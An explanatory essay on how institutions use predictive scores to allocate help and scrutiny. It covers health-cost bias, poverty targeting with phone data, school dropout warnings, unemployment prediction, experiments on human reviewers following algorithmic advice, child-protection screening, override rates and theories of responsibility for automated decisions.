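US health systems use software to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used records from a large hospital to examine one widely used model. The model did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile.

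The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. A correct cost prediction therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were.

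The researchers then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second target is also flawed, because it counts only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. Still, the hospital already had the records needed for this improvement.

### Finding poor households through phone records

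Governments of poorer countries often don't know what people earn, so many use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's living standard from survey answers on topics such as housing, education and possessions. Phone records are a cheaper alternative, since a model can learn how phone use differs between richer and poorer subscribers.

During the pandemic, Togo's emergency cash programme, Novissi, used satellite images to find poorer districts and phone records to find poorer subscribers. According to Devpolicy, a blog on development policy, this method identified 47% of poor people in the rural programme, compared with 33% when selection relied on geography alone.

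In Bangladesh, phone data identified 32% of the poorest households, while a proxy means test identified 52%, according to a 2025 working paper by Emily Aiken and four co-authors. This is consistent with the Togo result, because the phone model was compared with a map in Togo and with a detailed household survey in Bangladesh. Phone data may still be the better choice for a very large population, because money that a government saves on interviews can go to poor households.

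In Togo, 15% of people lived in households without a phone and risked missing the payments however accurate the model was. Those people may be among the poorest, and a programme can become more accurate on average while still missing the same households every time.

Ranking criteria can also change how people behave. Indonesia's later rounds of cash transfers ranked households partly by employment status and occupation. Formal employment fell by around 8% in the first year after those rounds, mostly because fewer recipients moved into formal jobs. Recipients may have feared that a visible wage would reduce their chances of future help. The effect was short-lived, and these programmes did not use machine learning. A model that people cannot understand might weaken the effect, because they would not know which behaviour to avoid, or strengthen it if they became more cautious about everything.

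### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

Identifying people who need help is useful only if someone then does something that helps them. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled pupils as high risk if that chance was below about 0.755, low risk if it was above about 0.815, and moderate risk if it was in between.

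*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 pupils. Of the pupils labelled low-risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The system was therefore good at sorting pupils by risk, but a school that helped those with the lowest scores first would have reached white pupils before non-white pupils at equal risk. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6.

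To test whether the high-risk label helped, the researchers compared pupils who scored just above and just below the threshold. These pupils were almost alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold would probably come from the label. They estimated that the label raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so it may have helped a lot or not at all.

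One possible reason is that schools did not know how to use the risk scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state recommended starting with high-risk pupils but gave no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did. Without those records, the state cannot tell whether the help did not work or pupils never received it.

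Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have done as well without individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within each school, pupils' race, gender and test scores were only weakly linked to graduation. Choosing pupils by school and district would therefore have identified a group at least as suitable for help. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach is also easier to act on, and a state can send money or training to a whole school.

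The argument assumes that help works about equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. If tutoring mainly helped pupils who were about to drop out, individual scores would be more useful. The result also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and the researchers caution against applying it to places such as New York City.

### A better model or more caseworkers

An agency can spend money on better predictions or on staff to see more people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared these options using the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long unemployment would last, then tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, Germany's definition of long-term unemployment.

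The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people were out of work (an R² of 0.15), which is typical of such systems. If an office screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells of unemployment, it would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed. Screening the 25% with the longest predicted spells would reach 56%, and screening about 40% would reach 75%.

For a simplified case in which outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, the paper gives this formula:

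Share found = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(*α*), Φ⁻¹(*β*); √R²) ÷ *β*

Here *α* is the share of people the office screens and *β* is the share in greatest need. Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a cut-off on a bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that a person falls beyond both the cut-off for the predicted outcome and the cut-off for the actual outcome, when the correlation between the two outcomes is √R².

Suppose an office has 10,000 jobseekers, of whom 1,500 will be long-term unemployed, and can screen 1,000. The formula gives these results:

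| Option | People screened | R² | Long-term unemployed people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 1,000 | 0.15 | About 350 |
| Better model | 1,000 | 0.25 | About 430 |
| More staff | 2,000 | 0.15 | About 600 |

The better model finds about 80 more people, and the additional staff find about 250 more. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the second gain divided by the first the prediction-access ratio, which is just over 3 here. The office should therefore hire staff unless screening another 1,000 people costs more than about three times as much as the better model. These counts are illustrative, since the formula somewhat understates how many people the real model found at this capacity.

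The paper concludes that better prediction matters most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most public systems fall in between, where adding screening capacity usually finds more people than improving the model. But the ratio compares two changes with no common unit, which in the example are a gain of 0.1 in R² and screening another tenth of all jobseekers. An agency may pay for a better model largely once, while it has to pay caseworkers every year. However, it may be unable to raise R² to 0.25, however much it spends, if the available records don't contain the necessary information.

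*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) also considers the cost of data. Researchers have linked the German employment records, but job offices do not yet use the linked data in their daily work. Before paying to make such data available, an office should ask how many more people it could find with it.

A simpler model can also free up money for staff. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues built a decision tree with four levels of questions that fits on one sheet of paper. It found 1–8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model, but the office could close that gap by screening somewhat more people. Caseworkers could also explain the tree's results to jobseekers. The comparison assumes that a false positive harms nobody, which is reasonable for an offer of careers advice but not for a child-protection investigation.

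### The worst-off or those who would gain most

A ranking by need puts the people with the worst prospects first, while a ranking by benefit puts first those whose prospects the help would improve most. The two can produce very different lists. Suppose an employment service has 100 places on a training course and can give them to any of three groups:

| Group | Chance of work without the course | Chance with it | Additional people in work from 100 places |
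|---|---|---|---|
| Low prospects | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Middle prospects | 40% | 65% | 25 |
| High prospects | 80% | 85% | 5 |

If the service gives the places to the people in greatest need, 10 more people find work, compared with 25 if it gives them to the middle group. Austria's decision to concentrate support on its middle group makes sense if gains follow a similar pattern. The 15 additional people who would find work matter too, and a course that rarely works can waste participants' time.

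The argument for helping the worst-off first is that a job may matter more to someone who would otherwise spend two years without one. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. It holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off the recipient is, but it does not always favour the neediest group. In the example, it would do so only if a job for someone with low prospects counted for more than 2.5 times as much as a job for someone in the middle. An agency that puts need first should be willing to defend a weight of about that size.

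A small expected gain may also result from unfair treatment. If employers turn down older women however well qualified they are, training will help these women little, and an agency that ranks people by expected benefit will offer them less of it. They might gain much more from a wage subsidy or from action against the employers. An agency should compare different kinds of help before it concludes that a group is hard to help.

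Need is usually easier to estimate than benefit. Past records show who stayed unemployed, but not what would have happened to the same people with different help. If advisers used to send the most motivated jobseekers on a course, the course will look more effective than it was. When there are too few places, an agency can address this by holding a lottery among people with similar scores, then comparing those who got a place with those who did not. Where the scores cannot reliably separate these people, the lottery is also a fair way to choose between them.

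In an emergency, ranking people by need and ranking them by how much they would benefit often give the same result, because a person sleeping outside in freezing weather both needs a bed most and gains most from it. The two rankings are more likely to differ for training, tutoring and other help that works better for some people than for others. Austria's plan was a compromise, since the low group would have kept most forms of support and lost only the expensive courses. A person in that group who would have done well on such a course would have depended on an adviser noticing.

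## What human reviewers do with a score

Institutions that score people often point out that a staff member makes the final decision. How much this protects people depends on which cases the staff member sees and whether they have the means and motive to disagree with the score.

### The mistakes a reviewer never sees

In the benefit department from the earlier example, reviewers open 400 claims that contain an error and 1,600 that the model flagged wrongly. They do not open the other 4,600 claims with errors. If they confirm all 400 real errors but clear only some of the 1,600 wrong flags, and the department penalises everyone they do not clear, it will penalise some people whose claims contained no error.

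| Share of wrong flags cleared | People wrongly penalised | Share of penalties that are correct | Errors nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 4,600 |
| 90% | 160 | 71% | 4,600 |
| 50% | 800 | 33% | 4,600 |
| 0% | 1,600 | 20% | 4,600 |

Reviewers who clear 90% of the wrong flags spare 1,440 people a penalty. If they clear only half, the department wrongly penalises 800 people, twice as many as it penalises correctly. In either case, reviewers cannot correct the 4,600 errors the model missed. In practice, they also clear some correct flags. If they cleared one in ten of the 400 correct flags, another 40 errors would go uncorrected.

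The same limit applies when a high score brings help. In the earlier example of a council with 100 places, a caseworker who reads the 100 top-ranked files can spot the 40 families who are not in serious trouble and free their places. But the caseworker has to read more files to find any of the 140 families who should have those places. A recruiter who reads only the first 50 applications is in the same position.

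Staff at child-protection hotlines consider every report whatever its score, so they can correct scores that are too low as well as those that are too high. The best evidence for human review comes from these hotlines, so it may not apply to a department whose staff see only flagged cases.

### Experiments with biased advice

In an experiment on hiring, people followed biased advice very closely. *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, analysed how 528 US residents, recruited through an online research platform, screened résumés for jobs such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good work histories, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour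 one racial group or the other. Participants had no advice in the first round. In the rest, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial preference the researchers controlled.

Across 1,526 usable rounds, participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no advice or neutral advice. For high-status jobs, they chose a white majority 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI showed a milder bias, which the researchers had measured in three real language models, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones.

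Most participants had little or no experience of hiring, and the equal résumés gave them no reason to reject the AI's advice. In a single round, following it was a sensible way to break a tie. The bias becomes visible only when someone adds up the results of many rounds, which a recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time rarely does. Participants also saw the candidates the AI had not recommended, whereas a recruiter with a filtered list might not.

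Wilson and colleagues also tried a remedy: some participants took a test of their unconscious racial associations before screening résumés. These participants appeared about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Employers should not rely on such a test to solve the problem.

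Professionals in Europe were much less willing to follow a machine, but they did not prevent discrimination either. EU law relies partly on human oversight to limit discrimination by AI, and researchers led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight has that effect. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game in which they could repay a loan. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

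About a third of the participants decided without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both models to the same small extent, so the warning made no measurable difference. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, only about 55% of participants chose the higher-graded one. Yet the advice still changed who got selected, because weak advice can be enough to reverse a slight preference. Without AI, participants favoured women over men. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men. The generic model also led to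 discrimination against Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to follow that advice even when other available information contradicts it. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model every time. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

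Rates of agreement differed greatly between the two experiments, probably in part because participants faced different choices. In the American experiment, the candidates were equal apart from the software's advice. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and participants had already stated which characteristics they preferred. Agreement with software therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the reviewer, so an employer cannot assume that its staff will behave like either group.

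People may also follow advice selectively. Earlier research reviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues found that people rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe. In Dutch experiments on decisions about teachers, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This held whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, and the experiments found no general automation bias. A further experiment with Dutch civil servants, run shortly after the childcare-benefit scandal, did not find the selective pattern. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

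Selective agreement with a score is harder to detect than blind agreement. If a reviewer rejects a third of all flags and those rejections mostly benefit one group, the review adds a bias that the model did not have, even though the reviewer appears independent.

### Child-protection staff who corrected the score

Staff in Allegheny County noticed many wrong scores caused by a software fault. For a time, the county's system miscalculated some inputs to its child-protection score, so screeners sometimes saw a number that was too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared staff decisions with both the score shown and the score that should have been shown. The study covered 11,802 reports and left out those on which staff had no choice, such as those the law requires the county to investigate.

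When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated around 30% of reports if the score was correct or too high, and almost 60% if it was too low. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. The staff had evidently found signs of risk that the faulty score did not reflect. They were also about equally likely to investigate the highest-risk families whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

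Scores that were too high were harder to correct. The system labelled some reports "mandatory", which meant that staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop them. Staff investigated 66% of the reports with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. The 9-point difference shows that staff had some ability to recognise a false alarm, but most families with a mistaken label were still investigated. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, because the faulty scores were often close to the correct ones, which were themselves only predictions.

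Staff may have done so well because they had heard the details of the call, could look up the original records, and had learned to assess families before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test these explanations separately. They also question whether people who join after a tool arrives will develop the same skill, which matters for any agency that expects experienced staff to keep catching errors.

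Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared staff at the same office with a hypothetical system that makes the decisions itself. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* repeats their earlier work with corrected data from the county.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
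| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The staff kept the racial gap far smaller than it would have been if the tool had decided alone. But the gap in staff decisions hardly changed after the tool was introduced, so they mostly prevented a wider gap rather than narrowing the existing one. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more children of both races, which may explain some of the larger gap.

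The corrected data reversed a different result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff who used it, but in the second it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better. Accuracy here means agreement with the tool's own targets, such as whether a child later enters foster care, while staff have to judge whether the current allegation justifies a visit.

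A randomised trial in Colorado gives the best evidence that a score can help people make decisions. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for randomly chosen households but not for the others. The trial covered 4,681 children. Using the score was voluntary, and the teams wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

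The researchers measured harm through hospital records, which the social workers did not control. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, a result just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), and all six components improved. The trial found no clear change in how often children were reported again or removed from home, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

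The teams achieved this without more investigations, and they did not simply shift investigations towards children with high scores. The score summarised a family's history with the agency but did not reflect the new allegation. Based on the teams' notes, Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff from searching through old records, so they could consider how the allegation fitted that history and whether the family's circumstances had changed. The benefits were mostly in complicated cases.

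The findings on race are less certain. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Teams with access investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so a few cases could have changed the size of this gap considerably. An early version of the paper also reported strong statistical evidence that the tool narrowed differences in harm between groups. The February 2026 version withdraws that claim because the researchers found an error in how their statistical software had run the test.

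The trial varied whether staff had access to the score, and people made every decision. It therefore shows directly that the score helped the staff. The evidence that the staff improved on the score comes from simulations, because legal and practical constraints prevented the county from letting software decide alone. In those simulations, teams with the score probably did better than the score alone, both in protecting children and in treating groups fairly.

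### What an override rate can show

Outside experiments, the figure that institutions can most easily produce is how often staff depart from the output. It varies enormously.

In 2014, Polish job centres began using a 24-question computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could receive. Staff could change it but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases.

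| System | What staff reviewed | Share they departed from |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Profile of an unemployed person | 0.58% |
| VioGén in Spain | Risk level after a report of violence | About 5% |
| Allegheny County | "Mandatory" label for an investigation | 34% |
| Benefit example, with perfect reviewers | Flag for a possible error | 80% |

These rates do not measure how good each system's reviewers are. Spanish officers could raise a risk level but not lower it, so their rate leaves out every case in which they thought the level was too high. The 34% in Allegheny applies only to the most serious label. Only one in five of the benefit model's flags is correct, so perfect reviewers would reject the other four, but they would almost never overrule a model that was nearly always right.

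Reviewers with the same override rate can also perform very differently. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 10 wrong, and two reviewers each override 1% of its decisions. One overrides exactly the 10 wrong ones, so every decision ends up correct. The other overrides 10 at random, which probably corrects none of the mistakes and creates about 10 new ones.

To judge an override rate, an institution needs to know how often the outputs are wrong and whether reviewers override the incorrect ones. The fault in Allegheny's system made it possible to check the second. For the Polish profiles, an override rate of 0.58% would reflect careful review only if the interview gave the right result more than 99% of the time, or if counsellors seldom knew anything that could improve on it. The first is implausible for a short questionnaire about someone's chances of finding work. If the second is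 true, the counsellors may have been conscientious, but asking them to check the profiles added little protection.

A high override rate does not guarantee fair decisions either. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Kentucky judges who received risk ratings for defendants when deciding bail. The judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which increased the racial gap in detention. An institution that reports its override rate should therefore break it down by group and by whether the override helped or hurt the person.

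### How review turns into ratification

The insurer Cigna is an extreme example of reviewers spending almost no time on each case. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's software checked whether the test or treatment on a claim was on the company's list of those accepted for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor could sign the refusal in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

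At 1.2 seconds each, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 refusals. At five minutes each, they would have needed 25,000 hours. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said that the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and does not deny patients care because it takes place after treatment. But a patient may still have to pay the bill, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. Any medical judgment behind those refusals was made when someone wrote the list, before the doctor signed.

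Less extreme targets have a similar effect. Suppose a benefit reviewer has eight hours to close 20 claims, but a proper check of bank statements takes an hour per claim. If the reviewer checks seven claims properly, that leaves an hour for the other 13, or less than five minutes each. The easiest way to close those 13 is to accept what the system proposed. If the manager records only the number of closed claims, nobody will see which ones the reviewer checked properly.

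More time helps only if the reviewer has information to check the score against. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists lack of time, context and skills as reasons why people rubber-stamp a decision that an algorithm has prepared. A caseworker who sees only the score and the same few fields that the model used has little basis for rejecting the score. Explaining the score may not solve this. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if Allegheny's screen had displayed the inputs, staff might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

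Fear of blame gives reviewers another reason to agree with a score. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that people may follow a computer's advice in order to limit their own responsibility. A benefit officer who confirms a wrong flag can point to the score, but one who clears a claim that later turns out to be fraudulent has to explain why they ignored a warning. Agreeing is therefore safer for the officer even when the flag is probably wrong, as in the benefit example, where four in five flags are wrong. Poland's job centres may have had this problem too, because critics of the profiling gave fear of supervisors as one reason staff so rarely changed a profile.

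Loyalty to an employer can work in the same way without any threat. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment, who saw their role as representing their company. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Such reviewers may notice that a system discriminates and still follow it, so training them to recognise bias would have little effect unless the guidelines also changed.

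Payment can push reviewers towards refusal even when they have enough time and the case file. In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, started a trial called WISeR in six states. Private technology companies use AI and other software to assess requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, before Medicare agrees to pay. Only a qualified clinician may refuse a request, not the software. But Medicare pays each company a share of the money Medicare saves when treatment that the company judged unnecessary does not go ahead.

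Suppose the share is 10% and a treatment costs $20,000. The company earns $2,000 if its clinician upholds a refusal the software suggested, and nothing if the clinician approves the treatment. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of the reviews, which should weaken this incentive. Some of the treatments in the trial also have a history of waste and fraud. The payment rule does not prove that any clinician has refused a sound request. To find out, Medicare could ask clinicians with no financial interest to judge a random sample of the refusals without knowing what the company decided.

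### When review works

Many governments require human oversight of their algorithms without evidence that people can provide it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 such policies with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the promise of oversight can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, and then show that their form of oversight works before deploying the algorithm.

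The Colorado trial appeared after Green's paper and makes his conclusion look too pessimistic for at least one kind of work. It also supports his remedy, because the county tested the tool with its own staff before making it available for every report. The teams there had several advantages at once:

- They knew the details of the new allegation, which the model did not use.
- They saw the score only after someone had read the allegation aloud, so they could begin to form a view of their own.
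- They discussed each report as a group and had to agree on the decision.
- They could investigate a child with a low score or decline to investigate one with a high score, without needing special permission.
- Their training included examples in which the score alone would have led to the wrong decision.

Nobody has tested which of these advantages mattered most. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved fairness more in larger teams, which suggests that discussion helped. Information that the model lacks is probably essential, since a reviewer without it can improve on the score only by predicting better than the model. The result may therefore not apply to a recruiter who sees only the résumé that the software has already processed.

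Group discussion is expensive, and no employer will convene five people for each of 2,404 applications. An institution can reserve it for the cases where review is most likely to change the result, such as those close to the threshold or those where the reviewer has important information that the model lacks. For the rest, it could use a simpler system and admit that the decision is automatic. Some applicants and claimants would lose a human check, but a check that took only a few seconds gave them little protection.

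Reviewers also need to find out whether their decisions were right. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed said they lacked feedback on their own decisions and on the AI's, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. In a benefit department, a supervisor could tell reviewers each month which of their decisions a later check or an appeal had reversed. That feedback would cover mistaken penalties better than mistaken clearances, because few claimants appeal against a decision in their favour. The department would have to recheck some cleared claims so that reviewers don't learn only to be lenient.

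Participants in the American hiring experiment could not have seen the bias from any single round, so someone other than the reviewer has to look for patterns across decisions. An employer can compare the software's recommendations with its recruiters' choices for each group over many vacancies. It can also hide the score for a random share of applications. If recruiters choose very different people when they see the scores, the employer knows that the software is affecting their judgment, but it must still find out whether the effect is an improvement.

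A direct way to test reviewers is to give them cases with known answers. The benefit department could add 50 old claims that it knows to be correct to the queue, each with a false flag, and make sure that the reviewers' decisions don't affect the claimants. If reviewers cleared 25 of the 50, their true rate for similar claims would probably lie between 36% and 64%. That range is wide, but it is enough to distinguish them from reviewers who clear 90%. Among the 1,600 people with wrong flags, clearing half instead of 90% would mean 640 more penalties.

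## Who is responsible when a person only signs off

A signature shows that someone approved a decision, but not that they thought about it. When the decision is wrong, the institution can say that a person approved it, and that person can say they relied on the score.

Suppose an agency pays a woman £900 a month in benefits. Her brother pays £1,800 into her bank account to repay a loan, and she sends the agency a letter to explain. A vendor's model classifies the payment as undeclared earnings and recommends stopping her benefit. The caseworker has four minutes for the file, because her manager expects her to close 120 a day. The caseworker's screen shows the payment but not the letter, which is among the scanned attachments. She approves the recommendation. An appeal restores the benefit three months later, but by then the woman has gone without £2,700 and owes her landlord £150 in late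 fees.

### Four senses of responsibility

| Sense | What has to be true | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | The harm would not have happened without the person's act or omission | True of many people, including the woman's brother |
| Being to blame | The person helped cause the harm, acted wrongly and has no good excuse | In dispute |
| Owing an explanation | Someone entitled to judge the conduct can demand reasons for it | The agency owes one to the woman and to the appeal body |
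| Owing compensation | A law or moral principle makes the person or institution bear the loss | The agency, even if nobody was at fault |

In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Thompson (2017) separates cause from blame. An act can be a cause of an outcome without being the only or most important one. A person is to blame only if they helped cause the outcome and can't be excused by ignorance or compulsion. Deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse. The brother's payment was a cause of the woman's loss, but he had no reason to expect it.

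*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. If the agency put the model's code on its website but nobody could demand reasons for the stop, the agency would not be accountable.

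The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm. The agency could pay the woman £2,850 and still owe her an explanation. It could also owe her the money even if nobody deserved blame for the mistake.

### The case against each party

The caseworker was the last person who could have prevented the mistake, and her approval implied that an official had considered the woman's circumstances. Thompson observes that officials who say they had no choice, as she might, usually mean that they disliked their options. A proper check of this file would have taken 20 minutes and left her 3 minutes and 52 seconds for each of the other 119. But she couldn't have checked every file this way, and nothing on her screen showed that this one needed it.

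The manager is easier to blame, because anyone could have worked out that the target was impossible to meet with proper checks. At 20 minutes each, 120 files take 40 hours. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for an error without foreseeing it, if they should have known that errors of that kind were probable. The manager could reply that a target of 24 files a day would have left 96 other claimants waiting. That is a real difficulty, but it was a reason to ask for more staff or to report that most files went unchecked, and it did not justify counting every approval as a review.

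The agency chose the model and the staffing, gained from the savings, and was the only party the woman dealt with. Bovens uses the term "corporate accountability" for cases where a forum holds the organisation itself to account, without having to establish what each official did. This suits compensation particularly well, since the agency can pay and change its procedures. But taxpayers fund the payment, and individual officials may feel no pressure to act differently.

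Suppose the vendor had found in testing that the model sometimes mistook loan repayments for earnings, and had disclosed this in a technical appendix to the contract but not on the caseworker's screen. The vendor could say that it told the customer and that the customer promised to check every proposal. That defence is reasonable if the vendor expected careful checks, but weak if it sold the product on the promise that each caseworker could close 120 files a day.

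Legislators come last in most discussions of blame, although they may have had the most power. Suppose they ordered the agency to cut overpayments by a fixed sum and required an official to approve each decision to stop payments, but provided no money for extra staff. Suppose they also let the agency stop payments before an appeal, so claimants who were wrongly cut off went without the money until someone corrected the mistake. Even if legislators could not anticipate every error, they could have anticipated that a savings target without a matching limit on wrongful stops would encourage the agency to stop too many payments.

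### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to find who is morally responsible for it. Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that the two usual solutions distort responsibility. The hierarchical one blames the person at the top, even for things they could not have prevented. The collective one spreads the blame across every member of the organisation, including a clerk who only scanned a letter.

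Thompson prefers to judge each person by what they did and what they could have done instead. This also deals with the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". The caseworker could say this about her colleagues, and the vendor about its competitors. If the excuse cleared one of them, it would clear everyone else who could use it, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore treats an act as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, assuming nobody else had been ready to do the same.

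Software involves more people in a decision, which makes it harder to hold any one of them responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed this problem of "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The others were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies the list to machine learning. One team may define the task, another may choose the data, and a third may adapt a model that another company trained. Developers can also present a wrong result as an ordinary statistical error, which makes it harder to tell a risk they had to accept from one they neglected.

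These difficulties are partly practical. Cooper and colleagues say that tracing harm through models built from other companies' components is a technical challenge that people can address. In the example, the vendor could record who decided which past payments counted as earnings in the training data, who tested loan repayments, and who approved the results. An investigator could then see whether someone overlooked the problem or knew about it and released the model anyway.

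Individual blame still has limits. If 200 caseworkers each wrongly approved stopping benefits for 15 people, 3,000 people would lose their benefits, but no caseworker would have made a mistake on that scale. Even the manager's fault might look small beside the total harm. Thompson concludes that after such a failure, institutions should name particular people to oversee how the organisation works and recommend changes. Those people can then be blamed if they ignore a known defect.

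The overseers need both independence and detailed knowledge, which can conflict. Someone from inside the agency may know how caseworkers cope with the target but be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues, while an outsider may be willing to criticise them but miss what is happening. Thompson also warns against inquiries that look only at structures. The commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and he argues that this made its report a worse guide for later decision-makers. An inquiry into the wrongful stop should establish who set the target of 120 as well as whether it was too high.

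### Does a learning machine leave a responsibility gap?

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that with some machines, nobody has enough control to be responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator is responsible when it works as specified, and the manufacturer when it is faulty.
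3. A machine that learns in use can change the rules by which it acts, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody can justly take the blame.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The executive misses a meeting, and his company loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular delay, because the lift had adjusted itself to the people in the building.

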